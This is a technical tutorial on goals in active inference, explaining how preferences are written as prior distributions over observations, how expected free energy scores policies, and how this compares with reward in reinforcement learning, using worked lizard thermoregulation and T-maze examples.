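# Goals in active inference: preferences as prior beliefs, and the comparison with reward

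## What is active inference?

Active inference is a theory of how an agent perceives, learns and acts. Karl Friston and his collaborators have developed it in neuroscience since the mid-2000s, and roboticists and machine learning researchers have also taken it up. The theory treats perception, learning and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between the agent's sensations and its probabilistic model of how those sensations arise. The agent can reduce this mismatch by revising its beliefs or by changing the world. Researchers have used the theory to simulate behavior such as reading, eye movements, navigation and addiction. Economists and AI researchers usually describe a purposeful agent as pursuing a separate quantity, such as utility or reward. An active inference agent has no such quantity, so its preferences must be expressed as probabilities.

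### A lizard and its model

A lizard makes little heat of its own, so it keeps its body temperature in range by moving between sun and shade. It has no direct access to its core temperature, only to noisy signals from its temperature receptors. The core temperature is a *hidden state*, s, and the receptor signal is an *observation*, o. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example, in which the feeling of warmth is the observation and the temperature of the heat source is the hidden state.

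The lizard's *generative model* is a joint probability distribution over signals, o, and hidden states, s, written p(o, s). It is the product of a prior and a likelihood. The prior, p(s), gives the probability of each hidden state before any signal arrives, and the likelihood, p(o|s), gives the probability of each signal in each state. In an invented example, the prior probability is 0.9 that the body is in range and 0.1 that it is overheated. The receptors signal "hot" with probability 0.8 if the body is overheated and 0.1 if it is in range.

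| | Hot reading | Mild reading |
|---|---|---|
| Body in range | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Body overheated | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Total, p(o) | 0.17 | 0.83 |

After a hot reading, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the body is overheated from 0.1 to 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47. The updated distribution, p(s|o), is the posterior.

The lizard's model may not match how the slope actually works. *A tale of two densities*, a paper on how to interpret the theory, uses a separate term, the generative process, for the real causes of the animal's sensations. The difference matters because an agent can act on a model that is wrong about the world and, by acting, change the world to match the model.

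### Surprise, and a bound on it

The *surprise* of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it: −ln p(o). For the lizard, a hot reading has a surprise of −ln 0.17 = 1.77 nats and a mild one has −ln 0.83 = 0.19 nats. (Nats are used with natural logarithms, as bits are with base-2 logarithms.) Surprise in this sense is not the feeling of being startled. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, think the word has caused so much confusion that they write "surprisal" instead. In their example, a fish is typically in water, so being out of water has high surprise regardless of what the fish feels.

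*Entropy* is surprise averaged over everything that might be observed:

H[p] = −Σ p(o) ln p(o)

The entropy of the lizard's two readings is 0.46 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. If the model's probabilities match how often each reading actually occurs, the average surprise over a lifetime equals the entropy of the readings. An animal that keeps its average surprise low therefore stays within a small range of conditions, which is roughly how a physiologist would define staying alive.

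One more quantity is needed. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far one distribution, q, lies from another, p:

D_KL[q‖p] = Σ q(s) ln (q(s)/p(s))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of the distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is 0.32 nats from the lizard's prior to its posterior, and 0.45 nats from the posterior to the prior.

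Now, the lizard could work out p(hot) by adding two numbers. A richer model doesn't allow this. To find the probability of an observation you have to sum over every combination of hidden causes, and de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives a sense of the scale: with only 80 unknowns that take ten values each, the sum has 10^80 terms. So the agent works with a substitute. It holds an approximate belief q(s) about the hidden states and computes the *variational free energy* of that belief:

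F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

where E_q means the average over hidden states, weighted by q. Everything in this expression is available to the agent, since q is its own belief and p(o, s) its own model. To see what F has to do with surprise, write p(o, s) as p(s|o) p(o):

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

F = D_KL[q(s)‖p(s|o)] − ln p(o) ≥ −ln p(o)

The divergence cannot be negative, so free energy is never below surprise. The two are equal exactly when the belief q is the true posterior. As Da Costa and colleagues point out, an agent that cannot compute the posterior usually cannot tell how far free energy is above surprise either. Free energy here is a statistical quantity. Its name and form come from thermodynamics, but it does not measure physical energy.

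The last line also shows the two ways to lower F: changing the belief q, which appears only in the divergence, and changing the observation. Suppose the lizard gets its hot reading and at first keeps its old belief, 0.9 in range and 0.1 overheated. Then F is 2.09. Revising the belief to the posterior removes the divergence of 0.32 and brings F to 1.77, the surprise of a hot reading. To get F any lower, the lizard needs a different observation. If it walks into the shade and the receptors read mild, surprise under the same model drops to 0.19. Buckley and colleagues say that perception tightens the bound on surprise, while only action lowers surprise itself.

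### Movement and planning

Theorists have built two kinds of agent on this basis. The earlier kind uses continuous time and continuous quantities. It predicts sensations and makes the predictions come true by moving, without choosing among plans.

Buckley and colleagues programmed a small example similar to the lizard. Their agent sits on a line with a heat source at one point, and the temperature falls with distance from the source. The agent senses the local temperature and how fast it is changing, but its model contains no heat source. In the model, temperature drifts towards a fixed value, which the programmers set at 4. The agent starts where the temperature is 20. At first they kept it from moving. When they gave its senses and its model equal weight, its estimate of the temperature settled between the sensed temperature and 4. (When they gave its senses far more weight, the estimate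 followed the senses.) Then they let it move. Inference had already reduced free energy as far as it could, and movement reduced it further. The agent travelled away from the source until both the sensed temperature and the estimate were 4. Its belief that the temperature around it drifts towards 4 was false, but by moving it got the sensations that the belief predicted.

For this to work, the agent must know how its movements change its sensations, and in the simulation that knowledge is hard-wired. Proponents argue that to move an arm, a real animal's brain only needs to predict the signals that the muscles and joints would send if the arm were already moving, because reflex arcs then move the arm until the actual signals match. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* extends this idea to the inside of the body, where predictions serve as set-points for the automatic reflexes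 that regulate it. Sweating in a hot mammal would be an example.

Reflexes of this kind respond to discrepancies that already exist, not to future threats. *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a paper on fatigue and depression, gives the example of long exposure to strong sun, which heats an animal immediately but dehydrates it only later. To prevent dehydration, the animal has to forecast it, and the discrete form of active inference includes such forecasts.

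In the discrete form, time runs in steps and the generative model is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard description of acting under uncertainty. At each step the world is in one of a finite set of states, and the agent takes one of a finite set of actions. The process is "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. It is partially observable because the agent never sees the state itself, only an observation that depends on it. The textbook version also attaches a reward to states and actions. Da Costa and colleagues leave the reward out and specify the rest with a matrix A for the probabilities of observations given states, matrices B for the transitions under each action, and a vector D for the initial state.

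With these in hand the agent can keep its beliefs current by a rule that van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, set out in its plainest form:

q(s_t) ∝ p(o_t|s_t) Σ p(s_t|s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) q(s_{t−1})

The sum runs over the previous state and carries the old belief forward through the action just taken. The factor in front then corrects the result using the new observation. The agent has no future observations yet, so when it looks ahead it only carries its belief forward. Suppose that in the shade an overheated lizard stays overheated with probability 0.2, and a lizard in range always stays in range. In the sun, an overheated lizard always stays overheated, and a lizard in range overheats with probability 0.4. After its hot reading, our lizard thinks it is 47 per cent likely to be overheated. It can now forecast that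 the chance of another hot reading is about 17 per cent if it moves into the shade and about 58 per cent if it stays in the sun.

The active inference literature calls a sequence of future actions a *policy*. The agent predicts the consequences of each policy, scores the policy by a quantity called expected free energy, and picks one with a low score. It carries out only the first action, then repeats the process at the next step. The number of policies grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so scoring all of them is practical only for short plans.

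### The principle and the recipe

Active inference is often presented with the *free energy principle*, the much bolder claim that anything that persists can be described as minimising the surprise of its sensory states. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) explains that the principle starts from things that exist and derives what they must be doing, whereas biologists commonly ask what things must do in order to exist. The derivation assumes that the system's states follow a regular flow with random noise added, that they settle into a stable long-run distribution, and that a boundary of sensory and active states separates the inside from the outside. Under these assumptions, the system's internal and active states tend to move so as to reduce surprise. Reading the internal states as *beliefs* about the outside is a further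 step, and de Vries, who favours the approach, says the dynamics do not force it.

Friston and colleagues call the principle almost tautological and compare it to the principle of least action in physics. No experiment could refute it as mathematics, though one can ask whether a given class of real systems meets its postulates. Someone who writes down a particular generative model for a lizard, however, is making a claim about lizards that could be false.

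Active inference, taken as a way of building agents, is a recipe for writing such models: choose the hidden states, observations and actions, assign the probabilities, and let the agent perceive and act by minimising free energy. (Usage varies. Da Costa and colleagues also use the name for the principle behind the recipe, and then distinguish it from the "process theory" of how neurons might carry it out.)

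The principle and the recipe are open to different objections. A critic of the principle may doubt that living animals satisfy its assumptions, or that a near-tautology can explain anything about them. A critic of the recipe may ask whether the models predict behaviour and whether the robots work. On the second point, de Vries concedes that the engineering case is still largely unvalidated beyond small-scale experiments. The recipe can be derived from probability theory alone, without the physics, so it would still be usable if the derivation of the principle were flawed. Likewise, a successful robot would be poor evidence that everything that persists minimises surprise.

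### Reward, and what is missing

Active inference is usually compared with *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents acting for reward. Reinforcement learning also has states and actions, but it adds a reward function, R, which assigns a number to each state or to each action in a state. For the lizard, R might be 1 for every minute in range and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to maximise *value*, the expected sum of rewards from the present state onwards, V = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)], where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. It learns or computes a policy, which in this field means a rule that maps states to actions rather than a fixed sequence of actions. The agent's goal is explicit in R, which a human designer usually specifies.

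The lizard forecasts a 17 per cent chance of a hot reading in the shade and 58 per cent in the sun. A reinforcement learner would look up the rewards to choose between sun and shade, but the active inference agent has nothing to look up yet. Both forecasts may be accurate without favouring the shade. If the lizard stays in the sun, it expects a hot reading, which is therefore less surprising than a mild one. Walking into the shade earlier cut surprise from 1.77 to 0.19 only because the prior gave a probability of 0.9 to its body temperature being in range. If the prior gave 0.9 to an overheated body instead, a hot reading would have a surprise of 0.31 and a mild one 1.31, and minimising surprise would keep the lizard in the sun until it died of heat.

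The mechanisms described so far let an agent make its beliefs and observations agree, but they don't determine what the lizard wants. Van Oostrum and colleagues assume that the agent comes with a preference distribution over observations, separate from its generative model. In the simulation with the heat source, the agent moved toward a temperature of 4 because the programmers chose that value.

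## How is a goal written as a prior over observations?

To choose between sun and shade, the lizard needs another probability distribution besides its forecasts, called the *preference distribution*. It covers the same observations as the forecasts, and gives high probability to those the lizard wants and low probability to the rest.

### From numbers to probabilities

In discrete models the modeller usually starts with a list of numbers, one for each possible observation. The literature calls this list the C vector. Higher numbers go to more welcome observations. A function called the *softmax* then turns the numbers into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each number and dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1:

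p_C(o_i) = exp(C_i) / Σ_j exp(C_j)

Suppose an animal in an experiment can get food, nothing or a shock, and the modeller gives these outcomes 2, 0 and −2.

| Outcome | C | Probability | C doubled | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 2 | 0.867 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.117 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Shock | −2 | 0.016 | −4 | 0.0003 |

Only the differences between the numbers matter. Food is 2 nats above nothing, so it is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as nothing, and nothing, in turn, is about 7.4 times as probable as a shock. If the modeller adds 10 to all three numbers, the probabilities stay the same. So a negative number is not a punishment in itself, and zero is not a neutral point. Doubling the numbers keeps the order but strengthens the preference, making food about 55 times as probable as nothing.

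The softmax never produces a probability of exactly zero, and Da Costa and colleagues also require every outcome to have a positive probability. The modeller therefore cannot rule out any outcome absolutely. Giving the shock a value of −20 makes it extremely improbable under the prior, but a large enough advantage elsewhere could still outweigh that penalty.

The numbers a paper gives for preferences may be unnormalised probabilities or inputs to a softmax, so it helps to check which. Van Oostrum and colleagues use the T-maze, a standard test in which one arm of a T-shaped maze holds a reward, the other holds a loss, and a cue at a separate location shows which is which. They give 3 to the reward, 2 to no reward and 1 to the loss, and call these an unnormalised distribution. Taken literally, that means dividing by the total of 6, which gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. A softmax of the same numbers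 gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the probabilities they report for the agent's policies fit the softmax. Under the softmax, an even gamble between reward and loss is exactly as good as a certain "no reward", because 3 and 1 average 2, whereas on the literal reading the gamble would be slightly worse.

### Why the literature calls it a prior

The preference distribution counts as a prior because it does not depend on what the agent has observed or plans to do. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, contrast it with the agent's forecasts. The agent makes a separate forecast for each policy, using what it has learned about its surroundings, whereas the preference distribution is the same for every policy.

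The word "prior" can still confuse readers, since the agent has other priors too. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, find it confusing on its own and write "preference prior" instead. A discrete model has up to five parts, which *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (2022) lists by letter. A, B and D are the likelihood, the transitions and the prior over initial states, all familiar from the lizard example. C holds the preferences. E holds a baseline leaning towards some policies over others, a sort of habit, so it concerns the agent's actions rather than their outcomes. If the lizard moves to a hotter slope, its B and D ought to change because the facts have changed, but its C can stay the same. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, likewise say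 that an agent's preferences belong to the agent, which would pursue them in any environment.

Keeping C separate from D also stops preferences from distorting perception. Suppose that the lizard is overheated half of the time on the hotter slope. With an accurate prior of 0.5, a hot reading should make it 89 per cent sure that it is overheated. If it instead used a prior of 0.9 for being in range because it prefers that state, the same reading would make it only 47 per cent sure. With a separate C vector, say 2 for a mild reading and 0 for a hot one, the lizard can expect heat and still prefer to avoid it. The preferred probability of a hot reading is then 0.12, which is much closer to the forecast for the shade (0.17) than to the forecast for the sun (0.58).

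Van Oostrum and colleagues keep the preference distribution out of the generative model, but Da Costa and colleagues put it inside and describe the result as an optimism bias, in which the agent scores preferred sensations as more likely. For the discrete agents this is mostly a matter of bookkeeping, as in both papers the forecast for a policy comes from the transitions, the likelihood and the current belief, without any help from the preferences. (Whether an agent that prefers an outcome also *expects* it, in any ordinary sense, is a separate dispute.)

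Da Costa and colleagues also explain how a preference could persist despite a lifetime of contrary experience. They suppose that humans are born with preferences for a body temperature around 37 °C and for levels of oxygen, carbon dioxide and glucose within a certain range. An agent normally revises its priors as it learns, but in the theory it is infinitely certain of the parameters of these preferences, so no amount of evidence can change them. A person who had a fever for a week would learn about fever but would still prefer a temperature around 37 °C.

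### Set points in the continuous form

The continuous form of the theory has no C vector, so the modeller writes the goal into the model as a prediction for the reflexes to fulfil.

A stripped-down case shows how. Assume that all the distributions are bell curves and that the agent keeps a single best estimate, m, of its temperature. The signal from its receptors is o and the set point is v. Free energy then reduces to two weighted squared errors:

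F = ½ w_o (o − m)² + ½ w_p (m − v)² + constant

The weights are *precisions*, the inverses of the variances. A high w_o means the agent trusts its receptors, and a high w_p means it holds firmly to its prior. Perception lowers F by moving m to the weighted average of o and v. Action lowers F by changing the body to bring o closer to m.

Suppose a mammal has a set point of 37 °C and receives a signal of 40. If w_o is 1 and w_p is 9, the estimate settles at 37.3. The signal is then 2.7 degrees higher than the model predicts, and reflexes such as sweating act to remove the discrepancy. As the body cools, the estimate falls too, and F reaches its minimum only when signal and estimate are both 37. If w_p is 1/9 instead, the estimate settles at 39.7 and the discrepancy is only 0.3, so the animal hardly sweats, even though it has correctly concluded that it is hot. The prior therefore works as a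 goal only if it has enough weight, relative to the signal, to keep the estimate close to the set point.

In this arrangement, which the discrete models avoid, one prior serves as both forecast and preference, and the resulting error in perception drives the movement. The simulated agent in the last section that moved away from a heat source worked this way.

A bell curve also restricts what the goal can be, because the log probability of a temperature falls with the square of its distance from the set point. Being two degrees off is therefore four times as bad as being one degree off. That suits "stay close to 37" better than "anything between 36 and 38 will do". A C vector can express the second kind of goal. Divide the lizard's temperature into four bands (too cold, cool, warm, too hot) and give them −4, 0, 0 and −4. The two middle bands then get a probability of 0.49 each and the outer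 ones 0.009 each, so the lizard has no reason to prefer cool to warm. If overheating kills faster than cold, the modeller can lower the last number to −8. Murray-Smith and colleagues regard it as characteristic of the approach that the goal is a whole distribution, whereas a thermostat has a single reference value.

### Observations or hidden states

So far, the lizard's preferences have been about its temperature readings. A modeller can instead define them over hidden states, so that the lizard prefers its body temperature to be in range, whatever its receptors signal. Both versions are common, and they differ when the senses are unreliable. If the receptors were cool but the body was hot, a lizard that prefers mild readings would be content, while one that prefers a body in range would not, provided it knows its receptors can mislead it. However, the second lizard has to rely on its beliefs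 about its body, which may be wrong, and the modeller has to decide in advance which hidden states exist. Da Costa and colleagues find preferences over observations most useful when the agent does not yet know the model or is still adding states to it. For example, an agent can have food as a goal while it is still learning where food comes from.

It might seem that one could translate freely between the two. In the setting of *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), where both sets of preferences have to agree with a single likelihood, the translation works in only one direction. Preferences over states determine preferences over observations, by the rule

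C_o = A C_s

where C_o and C_s are now probabilities, not the raw numbers that go into the softmax. If the lizard gives 0.97 to a body in range and 0.03 to an overheated one, its preference for a hot reading has to be 0.97 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 0.8, or about 0.12. Even if it gave all the probability to a body in range, the figure would be 0.1, because a healthy body sometimes produces a hot reading. At the other extreme it would be 0.8. A preferred probability of 0.018 for hot readings, which is what a C vector of 4 and 0 gives, corresponds to no preference over states at all. Van Oostrum and colleagues escape this restriction by choosing the preferences over observations freely, at the price of a distribution that may not match any condition the agent could be in.

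Even when preferences over states and readings match, they can differ in strength. One way to compare a forecast with a preference is to measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the forecast from the preference. Over the lizard's states, with a preference of 0.97 for a body in range, this divergence is 0.05 nats for the shade and 1.78 for the sun. Over readings, with the matching preferences, it is 0.01 and 0.59. The shade is better on both counts, but its advantage over readings is only a third as large. Da Costa and colleagues show that the divergence over states equals the divergence over observations plus a term that cannot be negative. They assume this term is close to zero when they replace one divergence with the other. It is zero if the observation reveals the state. For the lizard in the sun, with its noisy receptors, it is about 1.2 nats, twice the divergence over readings. So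 a modeller who moves the preferences from states to readings may unintentionally weaken the goal.

### Hard and soft goals

Torresan and colleagues call a goal *hard* if nearly all the probability is on one outcome, and *soft* if it is spread over two or more. They use a grid of nine squares, in which an agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. A hard goal might put 0.99 on the target square and split the remaining 0.01 equally among the other eight. For a soft goal, they base the probabilities on each square's distance from the target, in steps along the grid. For example, if each square's number in C is minus its distance, the target gets 0.44, the two squares next to it get 0.16 each, and the starting corner gets 0.008.

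The hard goal can specify one square and exclude all others. It gives no credit for a near miss, so a plan that ends one step short is no better than a plan that never leaves the corner. If an agent can only look a few steps ahead, all the plans it can see may therefore look equally bad. The soft goal ranks the near misses, which gives the agent a direction to move in. But it separates the target from its neighbours by only 1 nat, so an agent with some other reason to stay on a neighbouring square might do so.

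The distinction is one of degree. If the modeller multiplies the soft goal's numbers by 5, the target's probability rises to almost 0.99 and the ranking of the other squares stays the same. Torresan and colleagues ran simulations to see which kind of goal works better for an agent, and found that it depends partly on whether the goal also changes over time.

### One sense or several

An agent often has several channels of observation, and the modeller can give each its own preferences. The T-maze of van Oostrum and colleagues has three channels: the agent's location (four possibilities), the reward (three) and the cue (two). Only the reward channel carries a preference. The modeller expresses indifference to location and cue by giving equal values to all locations and to both cues. These flat preferences add the same constant to the log probability of every outcome, so they don't affect the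 choice between plans. If the agent goes to the cue's location, it must have a reason other than a preference for being there.

*Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* uses a single list of seven outcomes for a similar maze: the middle, the cue pointing left or right, and each arm with or without a reward. The C vector encodes a strong preference for the rewarded outcomes and a strong aversion to unrewarded arms.

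Listing preferences separately for each channel takes fewer numbers than listing every combination. The T-maze of van Oostrum and colleagues has 24 combinations of location, reward and cue, and three short lists cover them all. However, the numbers from separate channels are added together, so the strength of a preference in one channel cannot depend on what is observed in another. If the lizard's preferences are 2 for a mild reading and 2 for food, with 0 for the alternatives, then food is worth 2 nats more than no food whether the lizard is hot or not. A preference for food only when the lizard's body is warm enough to digest it requires a list of combinations, with a number for each.

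### Preferences that change over time

A plan runs over several steps, and at each step the agent compares the observations it forecasts with those it prefers. A *fixed* preference distribution is the same at every step, so an agent that prefers being at the door favors plans that get it there as soon as possible and keep it there, since every step spent elsewhere counts against a plan.

The alternative is a *time-dependent* preference, with a different distribution for each step. C then becomes a matrix with one column per step. *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition* (2022) allows for either form. To write "be at the door at step 5", the modeller leaves steps 1 to 4 flat, so that the agent has no preference about where it is during them, and puts a high number on the door at step 5. The goal "reach the door by step 5" is slightly different, because an agent that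 touches the door at step 3 and then leaves has met it without being at the door at step 5. To express this goal, the modeller needs a hidden state that records whether the agent has been to the door, and a preference about that state at the last step.

A modeller can also use the earlier steps to set intermediate goals, which Torresan and colleagues call *goal shaping*. In their grid, six routes reach the far corner in the minimum of four moves. A hard goal at every step specifies one of these routes square by square. The preferences then encode how to get there as well as where to go, so the modeller must already know a good route. If something blocks that route, the preferences still favour it.

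Some goals change when an event occurs rather than at a fixed time step. In a pointing task that Murray-Smith and colleagues describe, a computer user prefers one target until they have selected it and then prefers the next. The modeller cannot schedule this change because the step at which the user will select the target is not known in advance. Either something outside the preference distribution has to replace it when the target is selected, or the model needs to include an observation of which targets the agent has already selected.

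The same limitation appears in the mathematics. Van Oostrum and colleagues define the preference distribution over whole sequences of future observations, which could in principle favour any pattern. In practice, they note, modellers often replace it with a product of separate distributions, one for each step:

p_C(o_{t+1}, …, o_T) = p_C(o_{t+1}) × … × p_C(o_T)

An animal that wants to eat exactly once in the next two steps should prefer "food, nothing" to "food, food", and "nothing, food" to "nothing, nothing". If the prior is a product of separate distributions for each step, the first preference requires "nothing" to be more probable than "food" at step 2, because step 1 is the same in both sequences. The second preference requires the opposite. No pair of distributions satisfies both, even if the numbers in C change from step to step. The modeller has to add a hidden state for hunger,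 which falls when the animal eats, and attach the preference to that state.

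## How does the agent get from preferences to actions?

The agent uses its preference distribution to score each policy by its *expected free energy*, G, where lower is better. It turns the scores into probabilities, takes one action, updates its beliefs after the next observation and scores its policies again.

The T-maze is small enough to work through by hand. In this version, a rat stands at the centre, and the good arm is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The good arm gives food with probability 0.9 and a shock with probability 0.1, and the bad arm reverses these probabilities. A cue at a third location shows without error which arm is good. The rat always knows its location, so the only thing hidden from it is the *context*, meaning which arm is good. Its preferences are 2 for food, 0 for nothing and −2 for a shock.

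If the rat plans a single step, it has four policies: stay, go left, go right or go to the cue. Moving doesn't change the context, so the rat forecasts food in either arm with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and a shock with probability 0.5. At the cue, it expects "left" or "right" with equal probability. If it stays, it is certain to get nothing.

### Scoring a policy

The score has two parts:

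G = −(information gain) − (pragmatic value)

G(π) = −E_q(o|π)[D_KL[q(s|o,π)‖q(s|π)]] − E_q(o|π)[ln p_C(o)]

Here π is the policy and q(o|π) is the forecast of observations under it. The agent expects to hold the belief q(s|π) before the next observation, and would hold q(s|o,π) after it. *Information gain* is the average divergence between these two beliefs. Because the agent has not made the observation yet, it calculates the divergence for each possible observation and averages the results, weighted by the forecast.

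If the rat enters the right arm and finds food, the probability it assigns to the right arm being good rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If it gets a shock, the probability falls to 0.1. In both cases the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.368 nats. The cue takes the rat from 0.5 to certainty, a gain of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The rat gains no information by staying put.

*Pragmatic value* is the average log probability of the outcomes under the preference distribution. The softmax subtracts the same constant from every number in C, so the raw numbers are enough to compare policies. An arm scores 0, the average of 2 and −2, and the cue and the centre also score 0. The totals are therefore 0.368 for an arm, 0.693 for the cue and 0 for staying at the centre, so the rat's best choice is to read the cue.

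Theorists disagree about whether this score follows from minimising free energy, but most discrete models use it or a close variant.

### Risk and ambiguity

The literature often writes the same quantity as

G = risk + ambiguity

G(π) = D_KL[q(o|π)‖p_C(o)] + E_q(s|π)[H[p(o|s)]]

*Risk* is the divergence of the forecast from the preferences. *Ambiguity* is the entropy of the observations that each state would produce, averaged over the states the agent expects to be in. An arm is ambiguous because even a rat that knew the context could not be sure what it would get there. Da Costa and colleagues give switching on a light in the dark as an example of reducing ambiguity.

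To get from the first form to the second, write out the divergence in the information gain:

G = E[ln q(s|π) − ln q(s|o,π) − ln p_C(o)]

The average is now over states and observations together. Bayes' rule gives the belief after the observation:

q(s|o,π) = p(o|s) q(s|π) / q(o|π)

Substituting this cancels q(s|π) and leaves

G = E[ln q(o|π) − ln p_C(o)] + E[−ln p(o|s)]

The first average is the risk and the second is the ambiguity. (Van Oostrum and colleagues give the same derivation. One of their intermediate lines lacks the minus sign before ln p(o|s), but their result is right.)

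To check this on the maze, we have to put the constant back in. The rat can observe food, a shock, the cue pointing left, the cue pointing right, or an empty centre. The last three count as "nothing" and get a value of 0. The softmax then subtracts 2.354 from every number.

| | Stay | Either arm | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| Pragmatic value | −2.354 | −2.354 | −2.354 |
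| Risk | 2.354 | 1.661 | 1.661 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.325 | 0 |
| G | 2.354 | 1.986 | 1.661 |

Staying has a higher risk than reading the cue, even though the rat has no preference between them, because the preference distribution spreads its probability over several outcomes. A forecast with two possible outcomes matches that distribution better than a forecast with one, so risk falls as the forecast becomes more varied. Adding ambiguity cancels the part of this reduction that comes from noise. The forecast for an arm has an entropy of 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 is noise and the remaining 0.368 is what the rat would learn.

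The derivation assumes that q(s|o,π) is the exact posterior. If the rat's approximate inference were so poor that its belief would stay at 0.5 after reading the cue, the first form would count no information gain from the cue and give it a G of 2.354. The second form doesn't use the posterior, so it would still give 1.661.

If the modeller defines the preferences over hidden states, risk measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones. G then includes the extra non-negative term from the last section, even when the posteriors are exact.

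### From scores to choices

The agent turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, this time over policies:

q(π) = exp(−γ G(π)) / Σ exp(−γ G(π′))

The number γ is the *precision*. At a precision of 1, the rat goes to the cue with probability 0.34, to each arm with probability 0.245, and stays with probability 0.17. The cue is its most likely single choice, but the two arms together are more likely, at 0.49. The cue's probability rises to 0.62 at a precision of 4 and 0.93 at 10. At a precision of zero, the scores have no effect and the rat picks at random. Da Costa and colleagues interpret γ as the agent's confidence in its policies, which some researchers link to the firing of dopamine neurons.

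Precision differs from preference strength in that doubling γ doubles the weight of both information gain and pragmatic value, while doubling the numbers in C increases only the pragmatic part. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* distinguishes the random exploration that comes from low precision from the directed exploration that comes from information gain. Low precision can't replace curiosity, because a rat that chooses at random will sometimes try the cue but is just as likely to try anything else.

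Some versions add two more terms to the softmax: the habit prior E and the variational free energy of each policy given the observations so far. Van Oostrum and colleagues show that the variational free energy term matters only if the habit prior ties future actions to past ones. For example, an agent whose habits allow only "left, left" and "right, right" can infer its next move from evidence about its last one.

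When policies are several steps long, the agent still has to choose one action. It can sample a policy and carry out its first step, as in van Oostrum and colleagues' version. Or it can add up the probabilities of all the policies that begin with the same action and take the action with the largest total, as Torresan and colleagues do in their grid world. This second rule is deterministic, so the agent always takes the most probable action, even if its lead is small.

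### What the agent will pay for information

The rat reads the cue because entering an arm is, on average, no better than getting nothing. If the preferences are instead 3 for food and −1 for a shock, an arm has a pragmatic value of 1 and an information gain of 0.368, for a total of 1.368. The cue still scores 0.693, so a rat that plans one step ahead goes straight into an arm.

Both parts of the score are in nats, so a modeller who chooses the numbers in C also decides how the agent trades outcomes against information. The cue provides 0.325 nats more information than an arm does, so the rat will read it as long as that means giving up less than 0.325 nats of pragmatic value.

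The scale of the preferences can therefore determine whether the rat reads the cue, even if their proportions stay the same. With 2.2 for food and −2 for a shock, an arm averages 0.1 and the rat reads the cue. If the modeller multiplies all the preferences by 4, an arm averages 0.4 and the rat skips the cue. Pragmatic value has no upper limit, whereas the information about two equally likely contexts can never exceed 0.693 nats. An agent with strong enough preferences will therefore not seek information for its own sake whenever its options differ in average payoff.

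### Not knowing how the maze works

So far the rat has known the probabilities of food and shock in each context. An agent that has to learn them is uncertain about its model's parameters as well as the state of the world. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity* illustrates the difference with two questions about tea. "Is there milk in my tea?" is about a hidden state, and "What does milky tea taste like?" is about a parameter.

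To make the agent seek out such knowledge, modellers subtract *novelty* terms from G. Torresan and colleagues include one for the likelihood matrix A and one for the transition matrices B:

G = risk + ambiguity − E[D_KL[q(A|o,s)‖q(A)]] − E[D_KL[q(B|o,s)‖q(B)]]

Each novelty term is the expected change in the agent's beliefs about the parameters. In the discrete models, the agent represents these beliefs by counts of how often each state has produced each observation. An observation changes the estimated probabilities more when the counts are small. If the counts for food and no food are both 0.25 and a meal adds 0.5, the estimated probability of food rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If both counts are 10, the same meal raises it only to 0.51. An unfamiliar arm is therefore more attractive than a familiar one, and becomes less so with each visit.

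*Computational mechanisms of curiosity* simulates a rat that chooses between a safe arm with a certain small reward and a risky arm with a larger but uncertain one. The rat begins with a count of 0.25 each for winning and not winning in the risky arm. When the true chance of winning was 50 per cent, the rat explored the risky arm for about ten trials and then switched to the safe one. It estimated the chance at 50 per cent at both the start and the end, but by the end it was confident in that estimate. When the true chance was 75 per cent, the rat explored for about as long and then stayed with the risky arm.

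Ambiguity and novelty can therefore have opposite effects on the agent's choice. The risky arm's outcome is always unpredictable. At first this attracts the rat, because it might learn the odds. Once the rat knows the odds, the unpredictability makes the arm less attractive.

### Two steps ahead

Suppose the rat plans two steps, and once it enters an arm it must stay there, receiving a new outcome at each step. The usual shortcut is to score each step separately and add the results. With the original preferences of 2, 0 and −2, "cue, then arm" scores 0.693 + 0.368 = 1.061, and two steps in an arm score 0.736. But "cue, then cue" gets the highest score, 1.386.

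Van Oostrum and colleagues get the same ranking in their maze, where "cue, cue" has a probability of 0.091 and "cue, then right arm" 0.083. The shortcut counts the same information twice because it ignores that a second reading of the cue adds no information. This does little harm here because the rat carries out only the first action and then plans again. Once the rat knows the context, no location offers any more information about it, so the rat goes to the good arm, which has a pragmatic value of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6.

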